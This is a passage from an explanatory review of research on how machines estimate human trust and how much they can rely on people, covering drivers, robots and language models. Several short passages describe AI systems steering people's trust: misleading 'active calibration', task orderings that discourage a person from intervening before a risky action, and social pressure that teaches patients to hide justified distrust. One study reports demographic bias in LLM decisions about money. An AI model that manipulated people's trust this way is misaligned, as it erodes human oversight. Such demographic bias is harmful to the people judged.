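2. It works out what level of trust the driver's behaviour suggests. More time looking at the letter game, more use of the automation and a higher game score all suggest more trust.
3. It combines the two, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain.

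Suppose the prediction is 60 out of 100 with a variance (a measure of uncertainty) of 100, and the behaviour suggests 80 with a variance of 300. The behaviour gets a weight of 100 / (100 + 300) = 0.25, so the estimate moves a quarter of the way from 60 towards 80, reaching 65.

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues set the filter's parameters with data from 76 of the 80 participants and tested it on the other four. The error was below 10 points out of 100 for one driver and below 20 for the other three. Four people are too few to show how well the filter would work for drivers in general, and an error of nearly 20 points could hide a good deal of over-trust. Participants could also earn a bonus for a high score in the letter game, so they had a reason to look at the game whether or not they trusted the car.

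One of the four drivers reported less trust after a false alarm but then looked at the game more, used the automation more and scored higher. The filter's estimate of the driver's trust went up. The data are not enough to determine whether this estimate or the driver's own rating was more accurate at that moment.

A Kalman filter is a good choice when numerical readings arrive regularly and data from earlier drivers are available to set the parameters. It doesn't need a second task. *Continuous Trust Estimation Method Based on Kalman Filtering in Human-Machine Co-Driving* uses one with indicators taken from driving behaviour in different traffic events.

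### Using bodily signals

A driver who leaves the automation on and sits still provides little behaviour to interpret, but sensors can still measure their eyes, heart and skin. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier trained to recognise trust from these signals. Participants played Tetris in a driving simulator and had to take over when an obstacle or hazard appeared. Every 25 seconds they rated their trust from 0 to 10. The classifier used the signals from the 25 seconds before each rating to predict whether it would indicate "trust" (5 or higher) or "distrust" (below 5).

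The classifier was right 81.6 per cent of the time, but a program that always answered "trust" would have been right 78 per cent of the time, because 1,745 of the 2,229 ratings were in the "trust" group. The paper's main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of "trust" answers that were correct with the share of trusting moments the classifier found. The classifier scored 89.1 per cent, and always answering "trust" would have scored 87.8. Judging from the published figures, the classifier recognised only about three in ten moments of distrust.

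The signals contain some information, but it may not all be about trust. When Ayoub and colleagues used equal numbers of trusting and distrusting moments, accuracy was 74.8 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. Drivers who looked at the road more often tended to trust the car less, as one would expect. But a stronger skin response, usually a sign of arousal, went with more trust, whereas an earlier study had found weaker responses when trust was high and the task was easy. Ayoub and colleagues suggest that drivers who trusted the car may have been enjoying Tetris more. If so, the classifier was partly detecting enjoyment of Tetris, and might give the opposite result for a driver in traffic with no game to play.

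Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2019), in *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving*, found a similar problem in a study of 19 drivers, who adjusted their trust rating with buttons on the steering wheel. Drivers trusted the car less when it gave no hazard warnings than when it gave all of them, but their heart-rate variability did not change significantly. Rain affected pupil size and skin response without significantly changing reported trust, so a system that estimated trust from pupil size might have been responding to the weather instead.

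Bodily signals are therefore most useful as a supplement to behaviour, or when there is little behaviour to observe. Gaze is the best candidate for a car, because a camera can record it without attaching anything to the driver and because checking the road is clearly linked to trust. Sensors also fail. Ayoub and colleagues had to exclude 15 of the 74 people they recruited because of faults in the sensors or the simulator.

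### Predicting when a driver will switch the automation off

For some purposes, a car needs to predict the driver's next action more than their trust rating. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, predict both. Their model has one equation each for trust (T), perceived risk (R) and mental workload (W), and updates all three once a second:

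T(k+1) = a_T × T(k) + b_T × d(k) + c_T

R(k+1) = a_R × R(k) + b_R × d(k) + c_R

W(k+1) = a_W × W(k) + b_W × d(k) + c_W

Here k is the time in seconds, and d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. In each equation, a is the share of the old value that carries over, b is the effect of the construction zone, and c is a constant that raises or lowers the new value. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if at least one of three conditions holds: trust is above the driver's own trust threshold, perceived risk is below the risk threshold, or workload is above the workload threshold. The model is called hybrid because it combines gradual changes in the driver's mental state with an on-off decision. It has 12 parameters, three for each equation and three thresholds.

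In an invented example, a driver's a_T is 0.98, b_T is −0.01 and c_T is 0.016. On a clear road trust settles at 0.8, and in a very long construction zone it would settle at 0.3. If the driver enters the zone with trust at 0.8, it falls below a threshold of 0.6 after about 26 seconds. The model then predicts that the driver will take over, unless low perceived risk or high workload leads the driver to leave the automation on.

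The thresholds make different people's ratings easier to compare. At a trust rating of 0.6, a driver whose threshold for switching the automation on is 0.3 would use it, but one whose threshold is 0.7 would not. Jeevanandam and Jain suggest giving earlier warning of a takeover to drivers whose trust is far above their threshold, because drivers who trust the automation too much tend to take over badly. But distance from the threshold shows only how firmly a driver relies on the car. Determining whether that reliance is excessive also requires information about how well the car is performing.

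Jeevanandam and Jain tested the model on 16 people who each made one continuous drive through a simulated city with construction zones along the route. Drivers could switch the automation on and off as they liked, and rated their trust, risk and workload when the car stopped at certain junctions. The model is fitted to each driver using only that driver's data, and about eight minutes of driving is enough. Jeevanandam and Jain counted a fit as good if the error was no more than 0.1 for all three mental states and the model correctly predicted the driver's use of the automation more than 80 per cent of the time. The fit met the first condition for nine drivers and the second for 13, but met both for only seven.

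Even the figure of 13 overstates the model's success, because for three of those drivers it predicted only that they would never change what they were doing. These results also come from the same data that Jeevanandam and Jain used to fit the model. For the seven drivers with a good fit, they refitted the model to the first half of the drive and used it to predict the second half. The model's errors for one driver all stayed within 0.1. It was right about reliance more than 80 per cent of the time for four of the seven, but only 41 and 36 per cent of the time for two others, which is worse than chance. For one of the four, after about five minutes of observation and seven sets of ratings, it correctly predicted all three times the driver took over in the second half.

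The automation never failed in this experiment, though the drivers didn't know that. The model therefore has no term for failure, whereas the Beta model consists almost entirely of such terms. A model for a car that sometimes fails would need the terms from both, and these results don't show how their effects combine.

### Keeping a range instead of a single estimate

The models so far produce a best guess or a set of probabilities, and learning how uncertain those should be takes a lot of data. In their 2026 paper, Jeevanandam and Jain instead keep every combination of trust, risk and workload that is consistent with the evidence. They assume a maximum size for the errors in the model and in the driver's ratings, but don't assume that any error within that limit is more likely than another.

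For trust alone, the method might work as follows, again with invented numbers. Suppose the system starts with a range of 0.55–0.75 for a driver's trust. A second later, it widens the range to 0.53–0.77 to allow for a small unexplained change. The automation is still on, and this driver uses it only when trust is at least 0.60, so the range shrinks to 0.60–0.77. Then the driver reports 0.70, which could be wrong by up to 0.05, and the range becomes 0.65–0.75.

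If the driver had reported 0.40 instead, no value would have fitted all the evidence. An empty range shows that the model is wrong for this driver, so the system refits the model at the next rating. This is an advantage over a Kalman filter, which would produce a compromise estimate from the same report without flagging the contradiction.

Jeevanandam and Jain tested the method with 20 people on the same simulated route. They excluded two who crashed and three who never switched the automation on or off in the first part of the drive, because the system had nothing to learn from those three. For 11 of the remaining 15 drivers, at least 75 per cent of the later ratings were consistent with the estimated range. Judging by the percentages, each driver probably gave only about four of these later ratings, so 75 per cent would mean three out of four.

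An estimated range can also match a driver's ratings only because it is wide. Two drivers' ratings were all consistent with the estimates, but the range covered an average of 0.4 per cent of the possible values for one driver and 38 per cent for the other. The narrower range is precise enough to act on, but the wider one rules out too little to be much help.

The researchers also compared the method with a particle filter, which tracks 1,000 weighted guesses about the driver's state. They scored how well each method predicted whether the automation would be on or off, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The set-based method scored 0.74 at 15 seconds ahead and 0.82 at 60 seconds, compared with 0.72 and 0.76 for the particle filter. Scores varied so much between drivers that the difference at 15 seconds means little. Predictions oddly improved further ahead, perhaps because the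 longer forecasts happened to cover easier parts of the drive. The set-based method is fast enough for a car, since it updates its estimate once a second and each update took less than a tenth of a second on a desktop computer.

### How the estimates fail

Occasional ratings can miss the changes that a model needs to learn. One of the 16 drivers in the 2025 study gave the same workload rating throughout the first half of the drive. The model had no evidence of what would raise that driver's workload, and it failed to predict the changes in the second half. Jeevanandam and Jain's later estimator can detect some mistakes of this kind, but it can't correct them until the driver gives another rating, and in a real car the driver might never be asked for one.

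The samples are also small and unusually young. Both studies by Jeevanandam and Jain used drivers aged 19 to 33, while Ayoub and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues tested students. A model that works for a 22-year-old in a simulator may not work for a 70-year-old on a motorway, who has different eyesight, reaction times and driving experience.

People also react differently to the same event. In Sheng and colleagues' study, when the car gave a false alarm early in the drive, trust fell within ten seconds in 17 of 76 drives and rose in 11. Some drivers may take a false alarm as a sign that the car is faulty, and others as a sign that it is being careful. A model with average parameters would lower its estimate for all of them. Fitting a separate model to each driver avoids this, but the system then has only a few minutes of data on each driver, and the least at the start.

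More data would not solve the last problem, because trust is only one reason for relying on a machine. In the 2025 study, trust helped to explain when nine of the 16 drivers used the automation. Perceived risk alone was enough to model another three, and no threshold explained the behaviour of the other four. Workload mattered for just one driver, but participants had nothing to do except drive or supervise the car. Someone with a crying child in the back seat might switch the automation on because they are too busy to drive, even if they don't trust it. A Kalman filter that treats use of the automation as a sign of trust would raise its estimate, and the car might then try to lower trust that was already low.

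## Estimating how far the AI can rely on the person

An AI that shares work with a person has to decide which parts to leave to them. To do so, it estimates how far it can rely on the person, and Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, call this estimate artificial trust. It can be as simple as a number that the program adjusts as it gets evidence about the person and uses to choose its next action. They credit the term to Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021 to distinguish a machine's trust from a human's, which is called natural trust.

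### Able, willing and ready

Artificial trust applies to one task at a time. *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* (Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues, 2024) divides it into whether the person can do the task, whether they will, and how they would go about it. Timing matters too. In an example from Tielman and colleagues, an agent that could ask either of two people for help does better to ask the one who is nearby and idle than the one who is busy and far away.

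Suppose Dev is more skilled than Ella but is probably busy. Using invented numbers, the AI estimates a 0.5 chance that he is free, a 0.8 chance that he would agree if free, and a 0.9 chance that he would then succeed. Ella has little to do, and its corresponding estimates for her are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6.

Dev: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36

Ella: 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.51

The AI should ask Ella. In a car, readiness can change within seconds, which is why some cars monitor the driver's eyes.

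Willingness also varies by task. People may avoid a job because it is dull, tiring or far away, and an AI that recorded this as general unreliability would misjudge them. Centeio Jorge and colleagues propose a simulated rescue experiment to test an agent that takes on the tasks its partner likes least. They describe the design but report no results.

Much of the evidence an AI would need is hard to observe. Tielman and colleagues point out that some work happens out of sight, a message may turn out to be false only later, and one action seldom reveals whether someone has integrity. There is also no independent measure of a person's trustworthiness to check the estimate against. Both papers suggest testing whether the team does better when the AI uses the estimate. This test is sensible but not conclusive, because an AI that took most of the work away from a capable person might also raise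 the team's score.

### Matching a task's demands to a person's capabilities

The 2021 model by Azevedo-Sa and colleagues deals mainly with the first question, what the person can do. It works like this:

1. The designer chooses a set of capabilities and puts each on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Each task has a minimum requirement for each capability.
3. The machine keeps a range for each of the person's capabilities, with a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u. The range starts at 0–1, and the machine treats every value inside it as equally likely.
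4. If the person succeeds at a task whose requirement is inside the range, ℓ rises to that requirement. If they fail, u falls to it.
5. A surprising result widens the range. Success at a task that seemed too hard raises u, and failure at one that seemed easy lowers ℓ.

For a new task with requirement r, the machine's trust in that capability is 1 if r is at or below ℓ, and 0 if r is at or above u. Between the two limits it is

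(u − r) / (u − ℓ)

The machine then multiplies the results for all the capabilities, which assumes that they are independent of one another.

Suppose an operator and an autopilot fly a drone together, and landing it takes steering and judgement. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What the operator does | Steering needed | Judgement needed | Steering range afterwards | Judgement range afterwards |
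|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Succeeds | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5–1 | 0.4–1 |
| Fails | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Succeeds | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6–0.9 | 0.5–0.6 |

The next job, landing on a damaged roof, needs 0.7 for steering and 0.55 for judgement. The operator's steering gives (0.9 − 0.7) / (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.67 and their judgement gives (0.6 − 0.55) / (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.50, so the machine's trust in the operator is 0.67 × 0.50 = 0.33. The autopilot's ranges are 0.8–1 for steering and 0.3–0.8 for judgement, which gives 1 × 0.50 = 0.50. If only the chance of success matters, the autopilot should land the drone.

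This result is questionable because the procedure lowered the upper limit for both capabilities when the operator failed, though steering alone may have caused the failure. If so, the judgement range should have stayed at 0.5–1. The operator's judgement would then give 0.90 and the total would be 0.60, enough to win the task. The model needs to record the cause of a failure as well as the failure itself, which this version cannot do.

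Comparing only the chances of success may also be a mistake, because one party's failures can be worse than the other's. Suppose a good landing earns 100 points, and a failed one loses 100 if the autopilot is flying but only 20 if the operator is, because the operator usually notices trouble and pulls up. The autopilot's expected score is 0.50 × 100 − 0.50 × 100 = 0. The operator's is 0.33 × 100 − 0.67 × 20 ≈ 20, so the operator should fly despite being less likely to succeed. Tielman and colleagues suggest that an AI should perhaps err towards trusting people too much, especially in morally sensitive situations. With this kind of scoring, that means setting a large penalty for overruling a person who was right.

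The model is two-way because it can also predict how far a person trusts a machine. The difference lies in what happens near the limit of a capability. If a trustee's capability is known to be c, trust for a task with requirement r is

[1 / (1 + e^(β(r − c)))]^ζ

where β and ζ are positive numbers fitted to data. With ζ at 1 and β at 10, a machine whose capability exceeds the requirement by 0.1 gets a trust of 0.73, which allows for a person's lingering doubt. For artificial trust, β is made so large that the curve becomes a step: the person either meets the requirement or doesn't.

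Only the half of the model that predicts people's trust has been tested on people. In an online experiment, 284 participants rated how much sensing and processing four driving tasks required, watched videos of a simulated car attempting three of them, and rated their trust in it to do the fourth. The model's predictions were off by an average of 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.220 for a model that judged the similarity of tasks from their descriptions and 0.280 for one resembling OPTIMo. An error of 0.196 is slightly more than one step on the seven-point scale that participants used.

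In the simulation used to test artificial trust, an imaginary agent with two fixed capabilities attempted randomly generated tasks. The estimates became more accurate with more tasks, but they were based on success rates over many tasks, not the step-by-step rule above. Real people get tired, and they improve with practice. A method that assumes fixed capabilities could take a long time to detect either change.

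### Beliefs about the other side's beliefs

A correct estimate of someone's skill is not enough if the AI is wrong about whether they will listen to it. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, set out what each side would have to get right. They define the trust of one party, x, in another, y, as a belief:

T(x, y) = Bₓ(TW_y(x))

TW_y(x) is y's trustworthiness towards x, and Bₓ means "x's belief about". Trustworthiness depends on x as well as y because a driver may follow one assistant's instructions and ignore another's.

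Their example is a car that tells the driver what to do and takes over when it detects danger. Trust between them is appropriate on both sides when four beliefs are accurate:

- the car's estimate of what the driver can and will do;
- the driver's belief about how well the car performs;
- the car's estimate of how much the driver trusts it;
- the car's estimate of its own performance.

The third is an estimate of what the person believes. A car might correctly estimate that its driver brakes well but wrongly predict that the driver will brake when asked, because it hasn't accounted for the driver's view that its warnings are worthless.

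Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest calculating artificial trust as a weighted sum of the person's ability, benevolence and integrity. This is a formal proposal that they have not tested. A sum lets a high score on one quality make up for a zero on another, even when the person cannot do the task. With equal weights, a well-meaning and principled driver who has fainted would score (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. Multiplying the three scores would give 0, which is correct because the driver cannot steer.

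They also treat a person's trust in the AI as a sign of benevolence, so it should raise the AI's trust in the person. Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla (2020), in *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that the opposite will often be true. They imagine a person and a robot taking apart an electric car's battery, where the person positions the battery and the robot loosens the screws. Someone who trusts the robot too much may leave it to deal with a rusty screw it can't handle. High trust can therefore be a warning sign, and the robot should respond by trusting the person less and working more slowly or with less force.

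Whether the AI can rely more on a person who trusts it depends on the person's job. Someone who trusts the AI is more likely to follow its instructions, but someone who trusts it completely is likely to be bad at catching its mistakes. The driver of a partly automated car has to catch the AI's mistakes, so it would be dangerous to give drivers more responsibility because they trust the AI.

De Visser and colleagues describe mutually adaptive trust calibration, in which both partners keep adjusting their beliefs, attitudes and behaviour to each other. In passive calibration, each partner predicts how the other will act, sees what happens and corrects the prediction. In active calibration, a partner knows that the other is forming a judgement and tries to influence it, for example by admitting a weakness before it causes trouble. Past helpful and harmful acts add up to what the paper calls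 relationship equity. Partners with plenty of it can work informally, but those with little need explicit agreements about who does what.

Active calibration can also be used to mislead, and de Visser and colleagues acknowledge that a partner may hinder calibration as well as help it. The experiments they describe all measure people's trust in machines, so they don't show whether two partners who adapt at the same time would end up judging each other accurately.

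### Inferring what the person wants and can do

People rarely tell a machine their goals and limits, and each is hard to work out without the other. Suppose a robot is helping someone shop from a list it can't see, and the person doesn't pick up the cleaning fluid. Either the fluid isn't on the list or the person can't lift it.

In an example with invented numbers, the robot starts with a 50 per cent chance that the fluid is on the list. If it assumes that the person can pick up anything, it might expect them to leave a listed item on the shelf only 20 per cent of the time. After they leave the fluid, the chance that it is on the list falls to

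(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.17

But if the robot knows that the person can't lift the fluid, the person's leaving it is no evidence either way, so the chance stays at 50 per cent. A robot that ignores a person's limits may therefore misread their wishes.

Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, built a robot controller that estimates both the person's capability and what the person probably believes about the robot's abilities. It learns the person's capability by counting successes and failures, much as Guo and Yang's model does for trust. Its planner scores extra points when the person's belief about the robot is accurate, measured by how much the expected and actual chances of success and failure overlap. For example, if the robot succeeds at something 80 per cent of the time and the person expects 50 per cent, the overlap is 0.5 for success plus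 0.2 for failure, or 0.7 out of 1. When the person expects too much, the robot can increase the overlap by deliberately showing a limitation, such as hovering over an item it can't pick up.

Lee and colleagues tested the controller with a real robot arm and a table of goods. The robot couldn't pick up small sweets, and participants couldn't pick up the cleaning fluid. Half of the yellow cups were faulty, with marks visible only under ultraviolet light, so a participant had a 50 per cent chance of choosing a good one, while the robot had an 80 per cent chance. Each partner had six turns to fill a shopping list of eight or nine items, so neither could fill it alone. Of the 28 people recruited, half worked with the new controller and half with a standard one that inferred the shopping list but not the person's capabilities. The analysis covered 24 of the 28.

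Teams with the new controller scored significantly higher over the last three of five rounds. Participants' beliefs about the robot's abilities also moved closer to the truth. Those who had worked with the new controller reported more trust in the robot at the end, but the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.037). Trust was one of four questions the researchers compared, and the result would not pass the stricter threshold they applied to the scores. They found no significant difference in whether participants thought the robot understood their abilities, could infer their intentions or trusted them. Unlike the standard controller, the new one both estimated the person's capabilities and taught them about its own, so the experiment can't show which of these helped.

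Even when the robot knows what the person wants, the two may prefer different ways of doing it. Models of mutual adaptation, which *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* cites as earlier work, add an estimate of how willing the person is to change. Imagine a person and a robot carrying a table through a door, each trying to turn it a different way. Suppose that an adaptable partner gives way in 70 per cent of disagreements and a stubborn one in 10 per cent, and that the robot starts with no idea which kind it has. If the person holds firm twice, the chance that they are adaptable falls to

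0.3² / (0.3² + 0.9²) = 0.10

If the person seems unlikely to adapt, the robot should give way, even if its own route is a little better, because insisting would probably leave them stuck. With an adaptable partner, it could keep to the better route. This estimate should be used carefully, because a person who refuses to change route may have seen a step that the robot's sensors missed. It could also lead the robot to impose its route most often on the people who object least, whether or not the robot is right.

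### When a language model judges the person

A language model can judge a person from a written description, without a designer choosing capabilities and setting scales. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, ran 43,200 simulations with five models from OpenAI and Google, and asked 1,000 people the same questions. The questions were how to rate a senior manager, how much to lend a business owner, how much to donate to someone founding a charity, how many days to travel with a guide and how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The descriptions differed in the person's competence, benevolence and integrity, as well as their age, gender and religion.

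Both the models and the people usually put more trust in someone competent and honest, but the models reacted more strongly. Changing a manager's description from low to high competence moved the models' ratings by an average of 3.58 points, and people's by 1.57. The models were also more consistent. The correlation between a babysitter's competence and the hours granted was between 0.60 and 0.86 for the models, compared with 0.48 for people. People tended to see someone competent as kind and honest too, while the models judged the three qualities more separately.

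Some of the models' consistency may come from the study's design. Lerman and Dover ran each model many times but asked each question of many different people, who naturally disagree. One person answering the same question a hundred times might also look consistent.

Demographic bias was mostly stronger in the models than in people, and appeared mainly in the two decisions about money. Most models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman. Describing a loan applicant as Jewish raised the amount by roughly $2,000 to $14,000, depending on the model, and being 60 could raise a donation by as much as $1,700. Ratings of managers and babysitters showed little bias. The human sample came to only about 200 people per decision, so it could have missed biases that would show up in the much larger number of simulations.

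None of the five decisions involved sharing control of a machine, and newer models have replaced those tested. The findings still suggest two risks for a system that lets a language model decide how much control a person gets. Because descriptions affect the models' decisions so strongly, rewording the same driving record slightly could greatly change how much control a driver gets. Two drivers with identical records could also get different amounts of control because of their age or gender.

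A designer can check for bias by changing only the age, gender or religion in a profile and seeing whether the amount of control changes. Basing the decision on what the person has done would be safer still. The capability model does this by starting everyone with the same range of 0–1 and narrowing it only according to their own results. The drawback is that the machine has no useful information about a new partner for the first few tasks.

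### Whether a machine can trust anyone

Some researchers object to calling any of this trust. Tielman and colleagues report the view that only humans can trust, and that developers should speak of expectation or reliability instead. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) object on similar, sociological grounds to saying that people trust robots. They argue that trust between people is a commitment on both sides, which requires that the other party could betray you, that you submit to their judgement, and that each of you can make demands of the other. A robot can't betray you, although it can let you down by breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the philosopher Annette Baier made the same distinction. In her account, trust can be betrayed, whereas disappointment is the right response when something you merely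 relied on fails.

The objection applies at least as well in the other direction. A car that hands control to a drowsy driver has nothing of its own to lose, so it doesn't meet the definition of trust that applies to people. But this part of the dispute is about wording. If "artificial trust" were called a "reliability estimate", the drone's autopilot would still get the same score and the drone would land the same way. Wacquez and colleagues propose a middle ground, where trust is a practical, unreflective way of engaging with the world, including with machines.

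In *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?*, Zonca and Sciutti (2021) think that people behave differently when a machine shows confidence in them, because people generally return trust that others show them. Their main evidence is an experiment by Zonca and colleagues in which a participant and a humanoid robot called iCub each made perceptual judgements and then showed how much they trusted the other's. The robot's judgements were extremely accurate, and the researchers varied how much trust it showed in the participant.

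When the iCub robot showed high trust in participants, they didn't learn from its answers, apparently because they took its confidence in them as a sign of its incompetence. But they were reluctant to show their distrust if they expected to work with it again. The robot's show of trust seems to have changed what people were willing to reveal without making them value its judgement. Participants in the pasteurisation experiment didn't care how trustworthy they seemed to a machine, perhaps because the pump controller, unlike iCub, showed no opinion of them.

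Zonca and Sciutti also suggest that an assistive robot could withdraw its trust from a patient who doesn't trust it, which might prompt the patient to trust it more. They are wary of the reverse, in which a robot gives a trusting patient more autonomy than is safe. Withdrawing trust is also risky, because if the robot is unreliable, the patient's distrust is correct and social pressure would teach them to hide it. Trust ratings would then reflect politeness instead of trust, so a robot that displays its opinion of people should give more weight to whether they follow its advice than to what they say about it.

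## Building trust in the first interactions

When a person and an AI start working together, neither has much evidence about the other. Designers can still decide what to tell the person, which tasks come first and how much of the system's workings to show. These choices matter because people form judgments early. In the virtual-reality experiment reported in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), participants judged a simulated robot's reliability before they had seen enough of its work to know how reliable it was.

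### What to tell people and what to show them

An introduction can change how people behave even when the machine stays the same. In one simulator experiment, 40 people used a Level 3 car after an introduction that either promoted trust or lowered it. The group given the trust-promoting introduction spent less time looking at the road and more on another task. When they had to avoid a collision, they took over 1.15 seconds later on average than the other group. A car going 100 kilometres an hour travels 32 metres in that time. Six people hit the obstacle, all of them in the group whose introduction promoted trust.

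Telling people about a system's faults in advance does not necessarily lower their initial trust. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The More You Know*, told about half of 47 drivers that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors and trigger an emergency safe mode. These drivers also practised with such a malfunction. The others heard only that a safe mode existed. At the start of the drive, average trust did not differ significantly between the informed group (5.19) and the uninformed group (5.33). When the car malfunctioned, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among uninformed drivers, though it soon recovered. Among informed drivers it hardly changed (5.75 to 5.67).

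Only 23 people experienced the malfunction during the drive, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the practice. It does show that people can know about a fault without trusting the car any less. Their continued trust may have been reasonable here, since the safe mode dealt with the problem. But designers can't assume that a paragraph about sensors will make drivers watch the road more closely.

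Explanations during the task can also help. Kox and colleagues (2024) had 82 people send a robot on a simulated military mission in which it left the planned route. Trust held steady if the robot explained the change and fell if it didn't, and the explanation didn't add to people's workload. However, a project report on the grants database Grantome describes experiments in which status displays raised both operators' trust in a remote-controlled robot and their workload. The same project found that operators trusted the robot more when they were less aware of the situation around it. A simpler display could therefore get higher trust ratings because it hides problems.

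### Early failures and late ones

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) report in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* that a single mistake caused a large loss of trust in their earlier experiments. When the mistake happens also matters, but the evidence on timing is mixed.

Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, had people take a real robot through a slalom course while doing a second task. Operators could let the robot steer itself or share control with it, and its reliability dropped at different points in the run. Summing up this line of work, *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* says that early failures led to dramatically lower trust than later ones. A follow-up experiment found that a questionnaire at the end of the run did not reveal the trust lost after an early drop in reliability. In another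 experiment of 300 trials, trust declined even among people whose automated aid improved from 50 to 100 per cent reliability.

Lower trust did not make the slalom operators quicker to take control. In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues examined cases where operators changed mode after a warning about a wrong turn. When the robot's reliability dropped early, operators received more warnings before changing mode, perhaps because they had not yet seen the robot perform normally. Operators who received more warnings trusted the robot less but used its full autonomy more. The researchers suggest that these operators couldn't tell the robot's mistakes from their own, so they settled for the mode that was easier to use.

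Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found nearly the opposite. Each of their 364 participants saw an AI classify 14 images, with at most one false alarm. Trust at the end was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a serious error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. The differences were significant only for participants who played military operators, not for those who played social media moderators.

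Part of the conflict comes from when researchers measure trust. With the weights from the earlier Beta model example, one failure and nine successes give a final trust of 0.74 in any order, but average trust over the ten tasks is 0.64 if the failure comes first and 0.79 if it comes last. Freel and colleagues measured trust only at the end, when 13 correct answers had followed an early error. Their participants also had to view all 14 images. Early failures are still the greater worry in a system that people can switch off, because those who switch it off miss the later successes.

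### A robot that plans around trust

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, presents a way to calculate which task a robot should do first. In the paper, a person and a robot arm clear three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or picks up the object themselves.

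The robot plans with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A decision process treats a task as a series of states. In each state the robot chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with some probability for each possible result. "Partially observable" means that the robot can't see the whole state. It can see what is on the table but not how much the person trusts it, so it keeps a probability for each level of trust from 1 to 7. Chen and colleagues call their version the trust-POMDP. It has three parts:

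1. **How trust changes.** After each turn, expected trust is a × (old trust) + b. The values of a and b depend on the object and on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the person intervened.
2. **How trust affects behaviour.** Trust determines how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed with each object. That belief and the rewards determine how likely they are to let it try.
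3. **How the robot chooses.** It picks the actions with the highest expected total reward, counting each later turn 1 per cent less than the one before. An action can be worthwhile for its immediate reward, or because it reveals or changes the person's trust and so improves later turns.

Chen and colleagues estimated the first two parts using data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust in it after every object. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, and failures lowered it more when trust was high. Interventions left trust the same or slightly lower.

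### Why the robot starts with the bottles

The team scores nothing when the person picks up an object. The other rewards determine how confident a person should be before leaving the robot alone:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | Any |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | More than 67% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | More than 75% |

If p is the chance of success, letting the robot move the glass is worth 3p − 9(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is more than 0.75. For the can, the average is 2p − 4(1 − p), so p must be more than about 0.67. There is no penalty for dropping the bottle, so even someone who doubts the robot has no reason to stop it from moving the bottle.

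People don't follow such thresholds exactly, so the model gives a probability instead. If V is the average reward the person expects from letting the robot try, they let it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−V))

Suppose someone thinks the robot has a 60 per cent chance of moving the glass successfully. V is then 3 × 0.6 − 9 × 0.4 = −1.8, and they let the robot try only 14 per cent of the time. If the robot would in fact succeed, reaching for the glass first earns 0.14 × 3 = 0.4 points on average. Suppose instead that four successes with the other objects first raise the person's estimate to 90 per cent. V becomes 1.8, they let the robot try 86 per cent of the time, and reaching for the glass earns an average of 2.6 points, or 2.5 after the discount for waiting. Leaving the glass until last therefore earns about 2 points more than reaching for it first.

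Chen and colleagues compared this trust-aware robot with a "myopic" one that assumed trust never changed. In the myopic robot's model, waiting only discounted the reward, so it took the most valuable object first. Both robots always succeeded. In the online experiment, with 201 people, participants stopped the trust-aware robot 54 per cent less often at the can and 31 per cent less often at the glass. In the experiment with a real robot and 20 people, nobody stopped the trust-aware robot at the can. Interventions at the glass were 71 per cent lower, which with ten people in each group can only mean two instead of seven. Team scores were significantly higher with the trust-aware robot in both experiments.

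Average trust, however, did not differ significantly between the two robots. People who let the myopic robot move the glass at the start gained a lot of trust from seeing it succeed, which offset the effect of the interventions. The trust-aware robot did better because it chose the right time for moves that required people's trust. A robot with a fixed rule of moving the safest objects first would have done about as well. The experiments didn't include one, so they are stronger evidence for the value of a good order than for the value of estimating trust.

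### Failing on purpose

The same order, with bottles before glasses, is dangerous if the robot is good with bottles and bad with glasses, because its early successes persuade the person not to step in when it reaches for a glass. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that drops the glass nine times in ten. A success earns 3 points and a drop loses 9, so letting it try loses 7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8). The robot's best plan was to reach for the glass first, while the person was still likely to step in.

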